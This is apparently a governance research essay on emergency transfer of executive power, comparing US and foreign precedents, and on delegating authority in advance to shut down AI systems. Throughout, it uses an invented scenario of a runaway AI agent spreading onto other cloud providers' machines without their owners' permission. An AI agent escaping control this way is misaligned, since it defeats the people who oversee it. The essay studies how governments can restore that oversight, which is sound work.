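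The commission would address two of the complaints about Section 4, because the president could not dismiss its members and a medical examination would become part of the process. If the president refused to be examined, the commission would take the refusal into account.

The proposed commission would be too slow for an AI emergency. It could examine the president only after both houses had passed a resolution directing it to, and it would then have up to 72 hours for the examination and another 72 to report. The bill provides for recording a vice president's disagreement in the report, but the Constitution still requires the vice president's agreement before any power is transferred.

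The bill might also remove the faster route, in which the vice president acts with the Cabinet. *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity*, from the Office of Rep. Jamie Raskin, describes the commission as an addition, so that the vice president could act with either it or the Cabinet. The Congressional Research Service describes such a body as displacing the Cabinet's role. If that is correct, the vice president would have to wait for the commission even if the president were unconscious and all fifteen Cabinet secretaries were willing to act. The text of the bill does not settle the point, and a sentence expressly preserving the Cabinet's power would reduce the doubt.

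By 6 May the bill had 84 cosponsors, all Democrats, and had not moved beyond referral to two committees, according to The Lobby News' *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026). One was the House Judiciary Committee, which Raskin is now in line to lead (Barker, 2026, *Poised to head the House Judiciary Committee, Raskin considers impeaching Trump*). The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so he would have to introduce it again. The president could then veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Raskin presented the commission as a permanent institution but argued for it largely by criticising Trump's fitness, which makes Republican votes harder to win. A law that took effect only under the next president would be less open to charges of opportunism.

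### The night in the example

Suppose the confused head of government in the example is an American president, and the engineers need an order to the cloud provider between 03:00 and 08:00.

The quickest lawful transfer would be a Section 3 letter, which needs only the president's signature. His aides could truthfully tell him that he can have his powers back as soon as he asks. But if he is confused when he signs, the letter could be challenged, and he could cancel it minutes later with another.

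Section 4 would take longer to start and be harder to undo. Somebody has to reach the vice president, hear from the doctors, brief at least eight department heads on a weekend night and collect their signatures. If this took three hours, which is only a guess because nobody has used Section 4, the letter would go out at 06:00 and the acting president would have two hours to understand the AI problem and act. Calling the vice president as soon as the president falls would avoid much of the delay, and the White House can draft the letters years ahead. Reagan's counsel had begun an emergency manual on presidential inability in 1981, but nobody signed the transfer papers when Reagan was shot that March.

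On the clinic's reading, a president who objected at 06:30 would not regain his powers before 08:00. He could still phone the cloud provider and tell it to ignore the vice president. The provider's lawyers would then have to work out who was in charge, and a public acknowledgement from the Speaker and the president pro tempore would help them more than the text of the amendment.

The transfer would also help less than it seems, because the vice president would face the same legal uncertainty about shutting down an AI system. Section 4 is worth invoking if the president is issuing harmful orders, or if the emergency requires a proclamation that only a president can make, but it is excessive for suspending a few accounts. A president who recovered by noon on Saturday might have to wait until Wednesday to get his powers back.

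## How other governments replaced an incapacitated leader

Nobody has ever invoked Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, but several other countries have had to find a stand-in for a leader who could not govern. The table shows how long officials in each country took to publicly name an acting leader after the leader became incapacitated. In the invented case, officials have at most nine hours to do this, from the fall at 23:00 to the deadline at 08:00.

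| Leader | Date and trigger | Who chose the stand-in | Stand-in | Time to an acknowledged acting leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Yeltsin, president of Russia | 5 November 1996, heart surgery | Yeltsin, by decree beforehand | Viktor Chernomyrdin, prime minister | None |
| Boris Johnson, British prime minister | 6 April 2020, intensive care with COVID-19 | Johnson, by an informal request | Dominic Raab, foreign secretary | About an hour |
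| Ariel Sharon, Israeli prime minister | 4 January 2006, stroke | Sharon, by an earlier appointment | Ehud Olmert, his deputy | A few hours |
| Mohammed Shahabuddin, president of Bangladesh | 24 July 2026, resignation through illness | Nobody, because the constitution names the speaker | Hafiz Uddin Ahmad, speaker of parliament | Same day |
| Keizo Obuchi, Japanese prime minister | 2 April 2000, stroke | Disputed | Mikio Aoki, chief cabinet secretary | More than 30 hours |
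| Umaru Yar'Adua, president of Nigeria | 23 November 2009, left for hospital abroad | The National Assembly | Goodluck Jonathan, vice president | 78 days |

Johnson's delay is measured from when he entered intensive care, and Shahabuddin's from when he resigned, although both had been ill for longer. Six well-known cases cannot establish a typical delay, but they show what caused the delays.

### Russia: a decree before surgery

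Yeltsin avoided a gap in authority because he knew the date of his operation. RFE/RL (1996) reported that in September 1996, while resting before surgery, he told the defence, interior and security ministries to consult Chernomyrdin but kept control of the nuclear weapons himself. That division was workable while Yeltsin could still be reached. On 5 November, shortly before surgeons began a seven-hour heart bypass, he signed a decree that gave Chernomyrdin all his powers, including control of the nuclear arsenal.

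Yeltsin took back all his powers 23 hours after handing them over. "He woke up and signed the decree," his spokesman said, and doctors took him off a ventilator the same morning. His surgeon had said it might be at least a week before they could estimate how quickly and fully he would recover. Yeltsin was entitled to make decisions about Russia's nuclear weapons on the morning of 6 November, when he had just come out of major surgery. After a much smaller procedure, George W. Bush later waited for a medical examination before taking back his powers.

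A decree like this does not help when a president collapses suddenly. The Russian constitution has the prime minister stand in whenever a president cannot do the job, but it does not specify who determines that he cannot.

### Israel: a deputy already in place

Israeli Prime Minister Ariel Sharon had a minor stroke in December 2005 and was due to have a heart procedure on 5 January 2006, during which Ehud Olmert was to take over for a few hours. Sharon had a major stroke the evening before. Olmert was already the designated stand-in, so he became acting prime minister that night without a vote, a medical hearing or a signature from Sharon.

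Israeli law also limits how long a prime minister's incapacity can be treated as temporary. Under the Basic Law on the government, which has constitutional status, it becomes permanent after 100 consecutive days. In April 2006, after Olmert's party had won an election, the cabinet declared Sharon permanently incapacitated, effective from the hundredth day. The rule keeps an acting leader from running a country for years, but it doesn't apply on the first night of an incapacity.

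In March 2023, while Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was on trial for corruption, his coalition amended the same law. Under the amendment, only the government, not the courts or the attorney general, can start the process of declaring a prime minister unfit, and only for physical or mental reasons, according to JNS's *High Court ends marathon hearing over Basic Law shielding PM from removal* (2023). Three-fifths of the ministers can start the process by asking for a cabinet meeting on the subject. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the Knesset, Israel's parliament, may also need to hear a medical opinion, and extending the incapacity requires the votes of 80 of its 120 members.

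The amendment also abolishes "legal incapacitation", a category that earlier court decisions had recognised. The Kohelet Policy Forum, a think tank that supports the change, argues that the category bypassed the rule that only a final criminal conviction can remove a prime minister. Without it, the procedure does not cover a prime minister who is healthy but has a personal stake in the decision. In January 2024 the Supreme Court voted six to five to postpone the amendment until the next legislative period.

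### Britain: an informal request

Downing Street said in March 2020 that Raab would stand in if Johnson became too ill to work. Johnson went into hospital on the evening of 5 April and remained in charge for almost a day. When doctors moved him to intensive care, he asked Raab to deputise "where necessary". Raab later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had five minutes' notice.

No statute gave Raab the role. He chaired the main meetings while the Cabinet decided collectively, and on 16 April he announced that the national lockdown would continue for at least three more weeks. Other ministers accepted him as the person presiding over that decision, but ministers declined to say whether he had authority over nuclear weapons. Yeltsin's spokesman had settled the equivalent question in public within hours. An official who received an order from Raab had to rely on everyone else agreeing that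 he was in charge.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report noted that Britain had no formal arrangement to cover for a prime minister in an emergency and addressed this in its recommendations, according to Newswav's *Covid inquiry latest*. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also found that Johnson's government had often sidelined the Cabinet. That weakens the British fallback of relying on other ministers, because those who have missed the earlier discussions are poorly prepared to take over a decision at night.

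Northern Ireland has no ministers at all when its power-sharing government is suspended. The Inquiry also recommended that the authorities work out who would then take decisions that normally need ministerial approval. People planning for AI emergencies could ask the same question about a government that has just fallen.

### Japan: the missing list

Obuchi entered hospital at 1 a.m. on Sunday 2 April 2000, while his government was also dealing with a volcanic eruption on Hokkaido. His office at first claimed he had spent much of the day working at home. It announced his illness 22 hours after he arrived at the hospital, according to The Independent.

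Teijiro Furukawa, a senior official in the Cabinet secretariat, was one of the few people who knew Obuchi was ill. The Japan Times' *Bureaucracy had large role in political power play* (2000) describes how he and Aoki quickly arranged a late-night news conference and Aoki's appointment as provisional acting prime minister. Japanese law allowed a prime minister to designate a minister to stand in, but Obuchi had not done so before he fell ill. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Japan, a need for stability*, Aoki said that Obuchi had asked him to stand in when they spoke in hospital on Sunday, before the stroke that put Obuchi in a coma. Critics doubted that Obuchi had been able to name anyone, and the claim that he had came from Aoki himself.

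Secrecy caused most of the delay in Japan, since Aoki and Furukawa needed only hours to choose a stand-in. The cabinet resigned on 4 April, and parliament elected Yoshiro Mori prime minister the next day.

When Mori reshuffled his cabinet in December 2000, he named five ministers, in order, to perform his functions if he could not or if the post became vacant. He put his chief cabinet secretary, Yasuo Fukuda, first. Fukuda's job made him likely to hear early of a collapse. Later prime ministers have made similar lists when forming a cabinet. Such a list removes the need to rely on a private conversation at a bedside, and it still works if the first stand-in is on an aeroplane. It does not settle who declares that the prime minister cannot act.

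### Nigeria: 78 days without a letter

Nigeria took eleven weeks to transfer power from President Yar'Adua to his vice president, even though the vice president was healthy. Under section 145 of the constitution, the vice president became acting president when the president sent the leaders of both houses of the National Assembly a written declaration that he was on vacation or unable to work. Yar'Adua left for treatment in Saudi Arabia without sending one.

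- 23 November 2009: Yar'Adua left Nigeria.
- 12 January 2010: he told the BBC in an interview that he would return to work once his doctors cleared him.
- 13 January: a federal court ruled that Jonathan could use the president's executive powers but could not become acting president without a formal transfer, according to JURIST's *Nigeria court rules VP may take executive powers in president’s absence* (2010).
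- 22 January: the court gave the cabinet 14 days to resolve whether Yar'Adua was capable of governing.
- 27 January: the cabinet, whose members Yar'Adua had appointed, resolved that he was not incapable.
- 29 January: the court rejected a lawsuit by the Nigerian Bar Association and ruled that he did not have to transfer his powers.
- 9 February: both houses passed resolutions making Jonathan acting president.
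- 24 February: Yar'Adua returned but stayed out of sight, and his office referred to Jonathan as vice president.
- 5 May: Yar'Adua died, and Jonathan became president the next day.

According to the Mail & Guardian, the Senate reasoned that the BBC interview, broadcast around the world, amounted to the declaration that section 145 required. One senator from Yar'Adua's home state asked how a radio interview could be a written notice. A commentary in Sahara Reporters (2010) called the resolution "bad law" and warned that the National Assembly would be using powers the constitution had not given it. The resolution's supporters invoked the "doctrine of necessity", the idea that officials may depart from a constitution's exact wording to keep the state working. Opponents went to court, but Jonathan stayed in charge.

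Jonathan chaired cabinet meetings and sent troops to quell ethnic violence in the city of Jos before he had the title, the Financial Times (2010) reported. Soldiers who already knew him obeyed. A foreign cloud provider's lawyers would have found it harder to accept his orders, because the January court rulings gave him the president's powers but not the office.

Nigeria's Senate passed constitutional revisions in June 2010, JURIST reported. Under the amended section 145, if a president does not send the declaration within 21 days, a simple majority of each house can make the vice president acting president. That could have ended the 2009 vacuum in mid-December. The president's silence is no longer an obstacle, which no court had been willing to remove, but three weeks is far too long for an AI emergency.

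### France: asking the judges

In France, the Constitutional Council, a court with nine appointed members, decides whether a president is incapacitated. The government must refer the case, and an absolute majority of the Council must find that the president cannot carry out his duties. The president of the Senate then takes over most presidential powers, but cannot dissolve the National Assembly or call a referendum.

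France's Constitutional Council has never declared an ill president incapacitated. The president of the Senate has stood in as president twice, after Charles de Gaulle resigned in 1969 and after Georges Pompidou died in office in 1974. Pompidou had been seriously ill for some time, but his government did not refer him to the Council. The Council's judges are harder for a president to intimidate than ministers are, but they cannot consider whether a president is incapacitated until ministers ask them to.

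### Illness and absence in 2026

In his 2026 resignation letter, Bangladesh's president, Shahabuddin, described heart disease, kidney complications and a condition that sometimes made him briefly lose consciousness. The speaker of parliament took over the same day and explained that his oath as speaker already covered presidential duties, according to Xinhua's *Bangladesh parliament speaker assumes presidential duties after Shahabuddin resigns* (2026). The handover was fast partly because the president was lucid enough to write the letter, which he could not have done while unconscious.

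In South Africa, President Cyril Ramaphosa and his deputy, Paul Mashatile, were both on sick leave in mid-September. *House to Let* (Mzangwe, 2026) reported that ministers would represent Ramaphosa at public engagements where possible, and it mentioned no acting president. Ramaphosa may well have kept working in private, so there may have been no need for one. If both leaders are unable to act, a minister designated by the president is next in line under the constitution, followed by a minister chosen by the rest of the cabinet and then the speaker.

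South Africa defined the transfer of authority more precisely when its health minister was sick. Ramaphosa appointed Stella Ndabeni to perform all the minister's functions from 24 August to 30 September, according to the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa appoints Minister Stella Ndabeni as Acting Health Minister* (2026). Anyone who received an order from her could check that she had the authority to give it and when that authority ended.

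American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, and within hours a three-man council took over under Article 111 of the constitution, according to the Middle East Institute's *After Khamenei Iran enters its most uncertain transition since 1979*. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who was wounded in the same attack, succeeded him about a week later. Mojtaba has not appeared in public since, and television presenters read out his messages.

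Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in July that a six-member committee had made decisions "on the spot" during talks with the United States because communicating with "the top" was difficult, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. In December he said that the leader stayed hidden for security reasons, received regular reports, gave instructions and was in full control. Kommersant's *Власти Ирана объяснили, почему Хаменеи не появляется на публике* (2026) reported that Araghchi still had not met him.

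Article 111 also allows the council to take over while a leader is ill, but nobody has publicly invoked it for Mojtaba Khamenei. Outsiders cannot tell whether he is incapacitated or only hiding from another strike. Either way, the negotiators could not easily reach him, so they let a small group decide one subject without replacing him.

### Which arrangements would have worked by 08:00

The head of government in the invented case is confused, so any arrangement that depends on the leader's signature is unsafe, including Yeltsin's decree, Shahabuddin's letter and Nigeria's original rule. If the replacement had taken as long as Japan's did in 2000, an acting leader would have taken over on Sunday morning, almost a day after the agent was due to reach another provider.

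If he were unconscious, a stand-in named beforehand would probably be enough. If the handover were as fast as Israel's in 2006, an acting prime minister would have been in charge by the early hours of Saturday, around the time the engineers discovered the agent. If the stand-in were the minister on the flight, the Israeli cabinet would have to choose someone else, while in Japan the job would pass to the next person on the list without a meeting.

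Both countries would find it harder to replace a leader who objects. Japan's list does not establish who may overrule him. Israel's amendment requires a cabinet meeting and votes in the Knesset. These steps protect a healthy prime minister from rivals who invent an illness, but they would probably take longer than five hours. France's judges might be able to rule overnight, and a cloud provider would have good reason to trust their ruling, but they have never had to try.

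Britain is best placed to issue the narrow order the engineers need, despite having the least formal rule for replacing its leader. Any secretary of state could sign emergency regulations against the cloud provider without the prime minister. The gap the Inquiry identified would matter if the prime minister then rang the minister and forbade the order. He could also dismiss the minister, and no statute names the person who could tell officials to disregard the prime minister.

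## Who decided when no formal transfer was made

American presidents have formally handed over their powers only for scheduled medical procedures. Officials responded to the emergencies of October 1973, March 1981 and September 2001 without a handover, and a newspaper report suggests that aides partly worked around the president in April 2026. In all four crises the president kept all his legal powers. Those who acted therefore needed either authority of their own or good reason to believe they were carrying out his wishes.

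### October 1973: an alert while the president slept

In October 1973 a ceasefire was failing to stop a war between Israel, armed by the United States, and Egypt and Syria, armed by the Soviet Union. On Saturday 20 October President Richard Nixon had forced the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and calls for his impeachment grew within days. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, says he was reportedly drinking heavily. In Just Security, the Yale clinic's lawyers include severe alcohol abuse among the conditions that could make a president "unable" under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. But nobody could have used Section 4 of the amendment that week, because Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned on 10 October and Congress had not yet confirmed Gerald Ford to replace him.

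The Pentagon history gives these times for the night of 24 October.

- 7:05 p.m.: the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, phoned Henry Kissinger to say that his government would back sending Soviet and American troops to enforce the ceasefire. Nixon interrupted with a call of his own, distraught about his enemies, and said "I may physically die". Kissinger did not tell him about Dobrynin's message.
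- 9:35 p.m.: Dobrynin read Kissinger a letter to Nixon from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. If the Americans would not act jointly, Moscow would have to consider acting alone.
- Shortly afterwards: Kissinger asked Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, whether to wake the president. Haig said no.
- About 10:40 p.m.: seven officials began a meeting in the White House Situation Room.
- 11:41 p.m.: Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, their highest readiness for war with the Soviet Union since the Cuban missile crisis.
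- After midnight: the group sent two more aircraft carriers towards the war zone, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted an airborne division.
- 5:40 a.m.: a reply went to Brezhnev under Nixon's name, warning of "incalculable consequences".

None of the seven had been elected. Kissinger was both secretary of state and national security adviser, and one of his staff joked that the principals were "Kissinger, Kissinger, and Schlesinger". Kissinger had intended to hold the meeting at the State Department, but Haig pressed for the White House, where Kissinger would be acting as the president's adviser and could more plausibly claim to speak for him. The alert had a firmer basis, since Moorer issued it at the direction of the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, who belonged to the military chain of command. The letter had the weakest basis, because no subordinate has a right to threaten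 another government in a president's name without asking him.

Nixon's role is disputed. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, states that he did not see Brezhnev's letter until the next day and took no part in the discussions. The Nixon Foundation (2014) credits him with raising the alert and quotes his memoirs, in which he recalls telling Haig he should meet with Kissinger to plan a firm reaction, "even the shock of a military alert". Schlesinger remembered Haig occasionally leaving the meeting and returning with the president's answers. The Pentagon history suggests that Haig was pretending to consult Nixon, or that Schlesinger's recollection helped preserve the fiction that Nixon was in command.

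The record of a 10:20 p.m. call counts against Nixon's version. Haig told Kissinger that the president "has to be a part of everything you are doing", but when Kissinger asked again whether to wake him, Haig ignored the question. Nixon could have given his instructions only if Haig had already spoken to him without telling Kissinger, or spoke to him in the next hour and 20 minutes.

The officials misread the Soviets. Moorer pointed out that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that the Soviet airlift of supplies had suddenly stopped, which might mean the planes were about to carry troops. But Brezhnev had added the threat to act alone as a bluff, and Moscow had no serious plans to intervene. The officials' awareness of Nixon's weakness made the error worse. Kissinger told Haig, "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning president," but the Kremlin had only a dim understanding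 of Watergate.

Kissinger also had a stake in the decision, because he had secretly told the Israelis that they could keep fighting for a while after the ceasefire deadline. They had used the time to tighten their hold on an Egyptian army. Brezhnev suspected this, but Schlesinger did not know, so he helped decide how to answer Soviet anger without knowing one of its causes. Earlier that month, when Kissinger and the Pentagon disagreed about flying weapons to Israel, Nixon had settled the dispute by insisting on a full military airlift. On 24 October nobody in the room outranked Kissinger. Moorer did restrain him once, when Kissinger suggested telling the Israelis to attack the encircled army if Soviet troops moved in. Moorer warned that this would give Moscow a justification to intervene.

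Kissinger hoped to keep the alert quiet, and Moorer said this was possible. Schlesinger thought the idea was preposterous because thousands of reservists' families were getting phone calls. Dobrynin (1973) noted in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* that radio stations were reporting the alert before the White House called him. The Soviet leaders chose not to respond with their own alert, and the crisis eased within days.

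### March 1981: the Situation Room tapes

Haig was secretary of state when a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel at 2:27 p.m. on 30 March 1981. Reagan was awake when he reached hospital and joked with the surgeons before they operated. Vice President George H. W. Bush was in Texas, and then on a plane without a secure voice link to the White House. Senior officials gathered in the Situation Room, where the national security adviser, Richard Allen, recorded their discussions. He published extracts in *The Atlantic* in 2001.

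On the tape, Haig says that "the helm is right here" until the vice president arrives, and that this is so "constitutionally". He was wrong. After the vice president, the law puts the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore ahead of the secretary of state, and none of them could have taken over while Bush was alive and well. Shortly after 4 p.m., a White House spokesman could not tell reporters who was running the government. Haig hurried upstairs to the press room and announced, "I am in control here". He added that he was in touch with Bush and would check with him if anything came up. That was a reasonable description of what he was doing, but the public remembered his claim to be in control.

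Haig also told reporters that the military alert level had not been raised. Meanwhile, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had told bomber crews to be ready to take off sooner, because Soviet submarines were closer to the American coast than usual. The two men argued about it when Haig came back downstairs. Weinberger believed command of the armed forces ran through him while Bush was away. "You'd better read the Constitution," Haig replied. Weinberger had the better claim, since a defence secretary can direct the forces and a secretary of state cannot. But neither could have authorised the use of nuclear weapons merely because the president was unconscious.

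The officials could lawfully have ended the argument. Reagan's counsel, Fred Fielding, had drafted letters transferring the president's powers to Bush, but Richard Darman, a White House aide, took them and locked them in his safe. At the hospital, Reagan's closest advisers, James Baker and Edwin Meese, also decided against a transfer. Neale reads Section 3 as covering a sudden injury, and on that reading Reagan could have signed a letter himself before the anaesthetic. That would have meant asking him to transfer his powers within an hour of being shot, with a bullet still in his chest, and trusting his judgement.

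Bush landed near Washington at about 6:30 p.m. He refused to fly by helicopter to the White House lawn because he thought only the president should land there, and he was chairing the meeting by about 7. So for roughly four and a half hours, the president could not make decisions, the vice president was hard to talk to securely, and there was no acting president. By several later accounts, FBI agents collecting evidence at the hospital had also taken the card Reagan would have needed to identify himself when ordering a nuclear strike.

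The next morning Reagan signed a bill on dairy prices from his hospital bed. His staff wanted to show that he could work. Signing a bill that Congress had already passed is weak evidence of how he would have handled a call about submarines.

### September 2001: two orders on one morning

President George W. Bush was well on 11 September 2001 but hard to reach. He was visiting a school in Florida when hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center, and he then spent much of the day on Air Force One. He told the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, that his line to Vice President Dick Cheney kept cutting off. The Commission traced two orders that people tried to give that morning, one to land every aircraft and the other to let fighter pilots shoot at hijacked ones.

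| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:03 | The second plane hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:25 | The Federal Aviation Administration's Command Center stops all take-offs nationwide |
| 9:37 | A third plane hits the Pentagon |
| Soon after 9:42 | The Command Center's operations manager, Ben Sliney, orders every aircraft in the air to land |
| 10:03 | The fourth hijacked plane, United 93, crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back |
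| 10:10 to 10:15 | Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, authorises fighters to engage a plane supposedly approaching Washington |
| 10:18 to 10:20 | Cheney phones Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | The authorisation reaches the air defence centre controlling the fighters |

It was Sliney's first day in the job. The Command Center's staff asked headquarters whether to stop take-offs, then stopped them while executives were still discussing the question. When Sliney heard from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, he ordered all planes in the air to land. Controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft without an accident. The transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, also ordered the planes down, but by most accounts Sliney's staff had already begun landing them. *USA Today* reported in 2002 that when Sliney took the post, he asked his superior what the limit of his authority was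 and was told it was "unlimited".

The other order was late and based on wrong information. At 9:49 the Command Center asked headquarters whether to request fighters for United 93, and an official replied that "everybody just left the room". Cheney gave his authorisation seven to twelve minutes after the plane had crashed, because the Secret Service was following its projected path and did not know it was down.

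Cheney's right to give the order was also doubtful. Military orders go from the president to the defence secretary, and the vice president is not in that chain. Cheney and Bush both said that Bush had approved the policy in an earlier call. The Commission found no documentary evidence of that call, though it noted that the records were incomplete. Joshua Bolten, a White House aide in the shelter, suggested that Cheney ring Bush again to confirm, and there is a record of that call. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had gone outside to help the wounded at the Pentagon and did not join the main military conference call until almost 10:30.

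Even then, the air defence commanders did not pass the order to the pilots over Washington and New York, because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The pilots' instructions were to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld he understood the fighters had already brought down "a couple of aircraft", but they had brought down none. Other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base, outside the normal chain of command, after the Secret Service asked for help. Their pilots did have permission to shoot, so two sets of armed planes were over the capital under different rules. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew about the Andrews planes.

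At about 10:30 the people in the shelter heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away. Cheney again authorised fighters to shoot it down, but the aircraft turned out to be a medical evacuation helicopter.

### April 2026: a rescue in Iran

The latest case is the least certain. Iranian forces shot down an American F-15 on Friday 3 April 2026, and American special forces rescued the second of its two airmen that weekend (Stewart and Alaa El-Din, 2026, *US special forces rescue second F-15 airman from Iran*). Later in April, the Wall Street Journal reported that aides had kept President Donald Trump out of the room while they followed the mission minute by minute.

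*Behind Trump's Public Bravado on the War* (2026), reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes Trump screaming at aides for hours after the plane went down and demanding an immediate rescue. For 24 hours his team dialled into the Situation Room, with Vice President JD Vance at Camp David and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, at home in Florida. Trump was not in the meeting but got updates by phone. According to one unnamed senior administration official, he was left out because aides thought his impatience "wouldn't be helpful".

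Everything published since about the motive seems to rest on that one official's account. The Jerusalem Post changed "aides" to "military advisers" and wrote that they feared his "erratic temper" would jeopardise the mission, which is a much stronger claim than the original. The Yale clinic's lawyers also cited the story, with the word "reportedly". When a congressman repeated it, Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, told him he had been "duped by fake news", according to The Daily Beast's *Triggered Trump Goon Loses It Over 25th Amendment Call* (2026).

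Other accounts put Trump closer to the decisions. An earlier Journal article, which To Vima also carried under the title *A Downed Airman, a Mountain Hideout and a High-Risk Rescue in Iran*, reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, went to the Oval Office for a final order and Trump gave it at once. Trump's press secretary said he stayed in the Oval Office on Friday and Saturday to receive constant updates. The White House's *While President Trump Directed Heroic Rescue, the Radical Left Spread Deranged Lies* (2026) goes further, saying he commanded the mission from the Oval Office and the Situation Room. The White House issued that statement in response to rumours about his health, and it offers no evidence of where he was at any given hour.

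Most of this can be true at once, because a president can approve a rescue, wait in the Oval Office and take phone calls while others watch the live feed down the hall. If the unnamed official is right, the aides reduced Trump's chances of changing a decision but did not take one away from him. They could not legally have kept him out if he had insisted on coming in. Nothing in the reporting shows that he was medically impaired or that any order went out against his wishes.

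Gunfire forced the rescuers to abort their first attempt, and two transport aircraft sank into the ground at a makeshift base. Commanders brought in smaller planes under a contingency plan, and the Journal's articles mention no further request to Trump. That looks like ordinary military delegation, in which the president approves the aim and the commanders deal with setbacks. It would have been different if a setback had required a choice only Trump could make, such as widening the war to get the airman out, and the people on the call had decided when to tell him.

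### Holding the power and looking for it

Sliney's job gave him the power to stop flights, so he did not have to establish whether Bush was fit, reachable or in agreement. His controllers were already talking to the pilots, and every pilot understood the instruction "land at the nearest airport". Cheney, by contrast, needed Bush's approval, a working line of communication, a commander willing to pass the order on and pilots who knew what it meant.

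The comparison is a little unfair to Cheney. Grounding aircraft strands people and costs a great deal of money, but the planes can take off again. Shooting down an airliner kills everyone on board, so it was right to reserve that order for the most senior officials. If Sliney had been able to order fighters to fire as easily as he ordered planes to land, the helicopter's crew might well have died. The senior officials' mistake was not settling beforehand how the order would reach pilots, or what pilots should do when they received it.

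Restarting was never Sliney's decision. Mineta reopened the airspace two days later, once the government had new security rules for the airlines.

In the invented case, the developer's engineers are in Sliney's position with their own servers. The cloud provider's night staff are more like the air defence commanders, who were in radio contact with the pilots but withheld a message because they did not know what it would lead to.

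### How much luck improvisation needed

Improvisation arguably worked. Kissinger wrote that his colleagues' dedication had carried them through a "crisis of authority", and the Soviet troops he feared in 1973 never arrived. In 1981 the officials in the Situation Room kept the government running until Vice President Bush returned, without a transfer that Reagan's supporters might have resented. Defenders can add that formal procedures would have done no better. Section 4 was unavailable in 1973, and it would not have applied on 11 September because President George W. Bush was fit to serve.

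But the officials made serious mistakes in the first three cases, and other people's behaviour kept those mistakes from doing more harm. In 1973 Brezhnev was bluffing and did not respond to the American alert. During Reagan's operation, the secretaries of state and defence disagreed about who commanded American forces, but no foreign government tested the United States. On 11 September the air defences failed to stop any of the hijacked planes, and the passengers of United 93 stopped their hijackers. The Commission doubted that fighters would have intercepted the plane if the passengers had not acted.

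A better test is what would have happened if Soviet transport planes had left for Egypt at 2 a.m. on 25 October 1973. The group had agreed that only American troops could contain a Soviet force, and Haig feared that the two armies would end up fighting. Moorer thought the Middle East "the worst place in the world" for such a war. The seven officials could raise an alert on Schlesinger's authority, but they had no comparable basis for sending soldiers into battle against the Soviet Union. They would have had to wake Nixon, whom two of them thought too distraught to join the discussion.

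Improvisation is most dependable for a first step that somebody present already has the power to take and can later undo. In 1981 Haig and Weinberger could safely argue about who was in charge because no order depended on the answer, but in the invented case an order already depends on it at 03:00.

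## Delegating the shutdown decision in advance

Ben Sliney could order every aircraft over the United States to land because that power came with his job. A government can give an official the same kind of authority over a runaway AI system through a delegation, a written grant of power to make a decision without asking for approval. A leader signs an advance delegation before any crisis, and it takes effect when stated conditions are met. The people who rely on it during a crisis cannot ask its author what it means, so clear drafting matters a great deal.

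### What the document has to settle

The power to order a shutdown should go to offices, not named people, so that the delegation still works after a reshuffle. It should list several offices in a fixed order, with a time limit after which the decision passes to the next one. Japan's list of stand-ins has such an order, but each person on it would take over all the prime minister's functions, whereas a delegation can transfer a single decision.

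The trigger is the hardest part to write. It can depend on the leader's condition, so that an official may act only if the leader is unconscious or out of reach. The official must then confirm the leader's condition before acting on the AI, and can't act if the leader is confused but still answers the telephone. Alternatively, the trigger can depend only on the event, such as an AI agent running on machines without their owners' permission. Nobody then has to judge whether the leader is fit, but a fit leader also loses the decision. That matters little for suspending a few accounts but a great deal for cutting off a region's internet.

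The delegation should list every action it permits. "Suspend the accounts the agent opened" is safer than "take all necessary measures", because the person holding the power may be tired, junior or deceived. A list also lets lawyers for whoever receives an order check that the order is permitted.

A shutdown order should lapse after some hours unless somebody renews it. The delegation should lapse after a year or so, because otherwise an office on the list could be abolished without anyone noticing.

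The leader must also be able to cancel the delegation, and a confused leader might do so during a crisis. The drafter can reduce this risk by requiring separate acts to cancel the delegation and to cancel an order already made under it, and by specifying the form each must take.

### The law on delegation and acting officials

The main US statute is section 301 of title 3 of the US Code, which dates from the early 1950s. It lets the president authorize the head of any department or agency, or any official whose appointment needs the Senate's consent, to perform a function that a law gives to the president. The official then needs no further approval. The president must make the grant in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He can attach conditions, can revoke the grant at any time, and remains responsible for what the official does.

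Publishing the delegation would help in an AI emergency, because a cloud provider's lawyer could look up the caller's authority at any hour. Section 301 does not allow delegation to the vice president or most White House staff, so it could not have given Cheney an authority of his own on 11 September. The next section of the code preserves any other power that presidents have to delegate, but an official relying on that power would have less proof of authority to show someone who doubted the order.

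A president can delegate only powers that he has. No statute expressly lets him shut down an AI system, so for now he could delegate only powers in laws on exports, defence production and foreign emergencies, which fit this purpose poorly. He must also use some powers himself. On 3 April 1981, four days after Reagan was shot, Justice Department lawyers advised that a president can delegate most functions that statutes give him, but not certain constitutional ones, such as vetoing bills and granting pardons.

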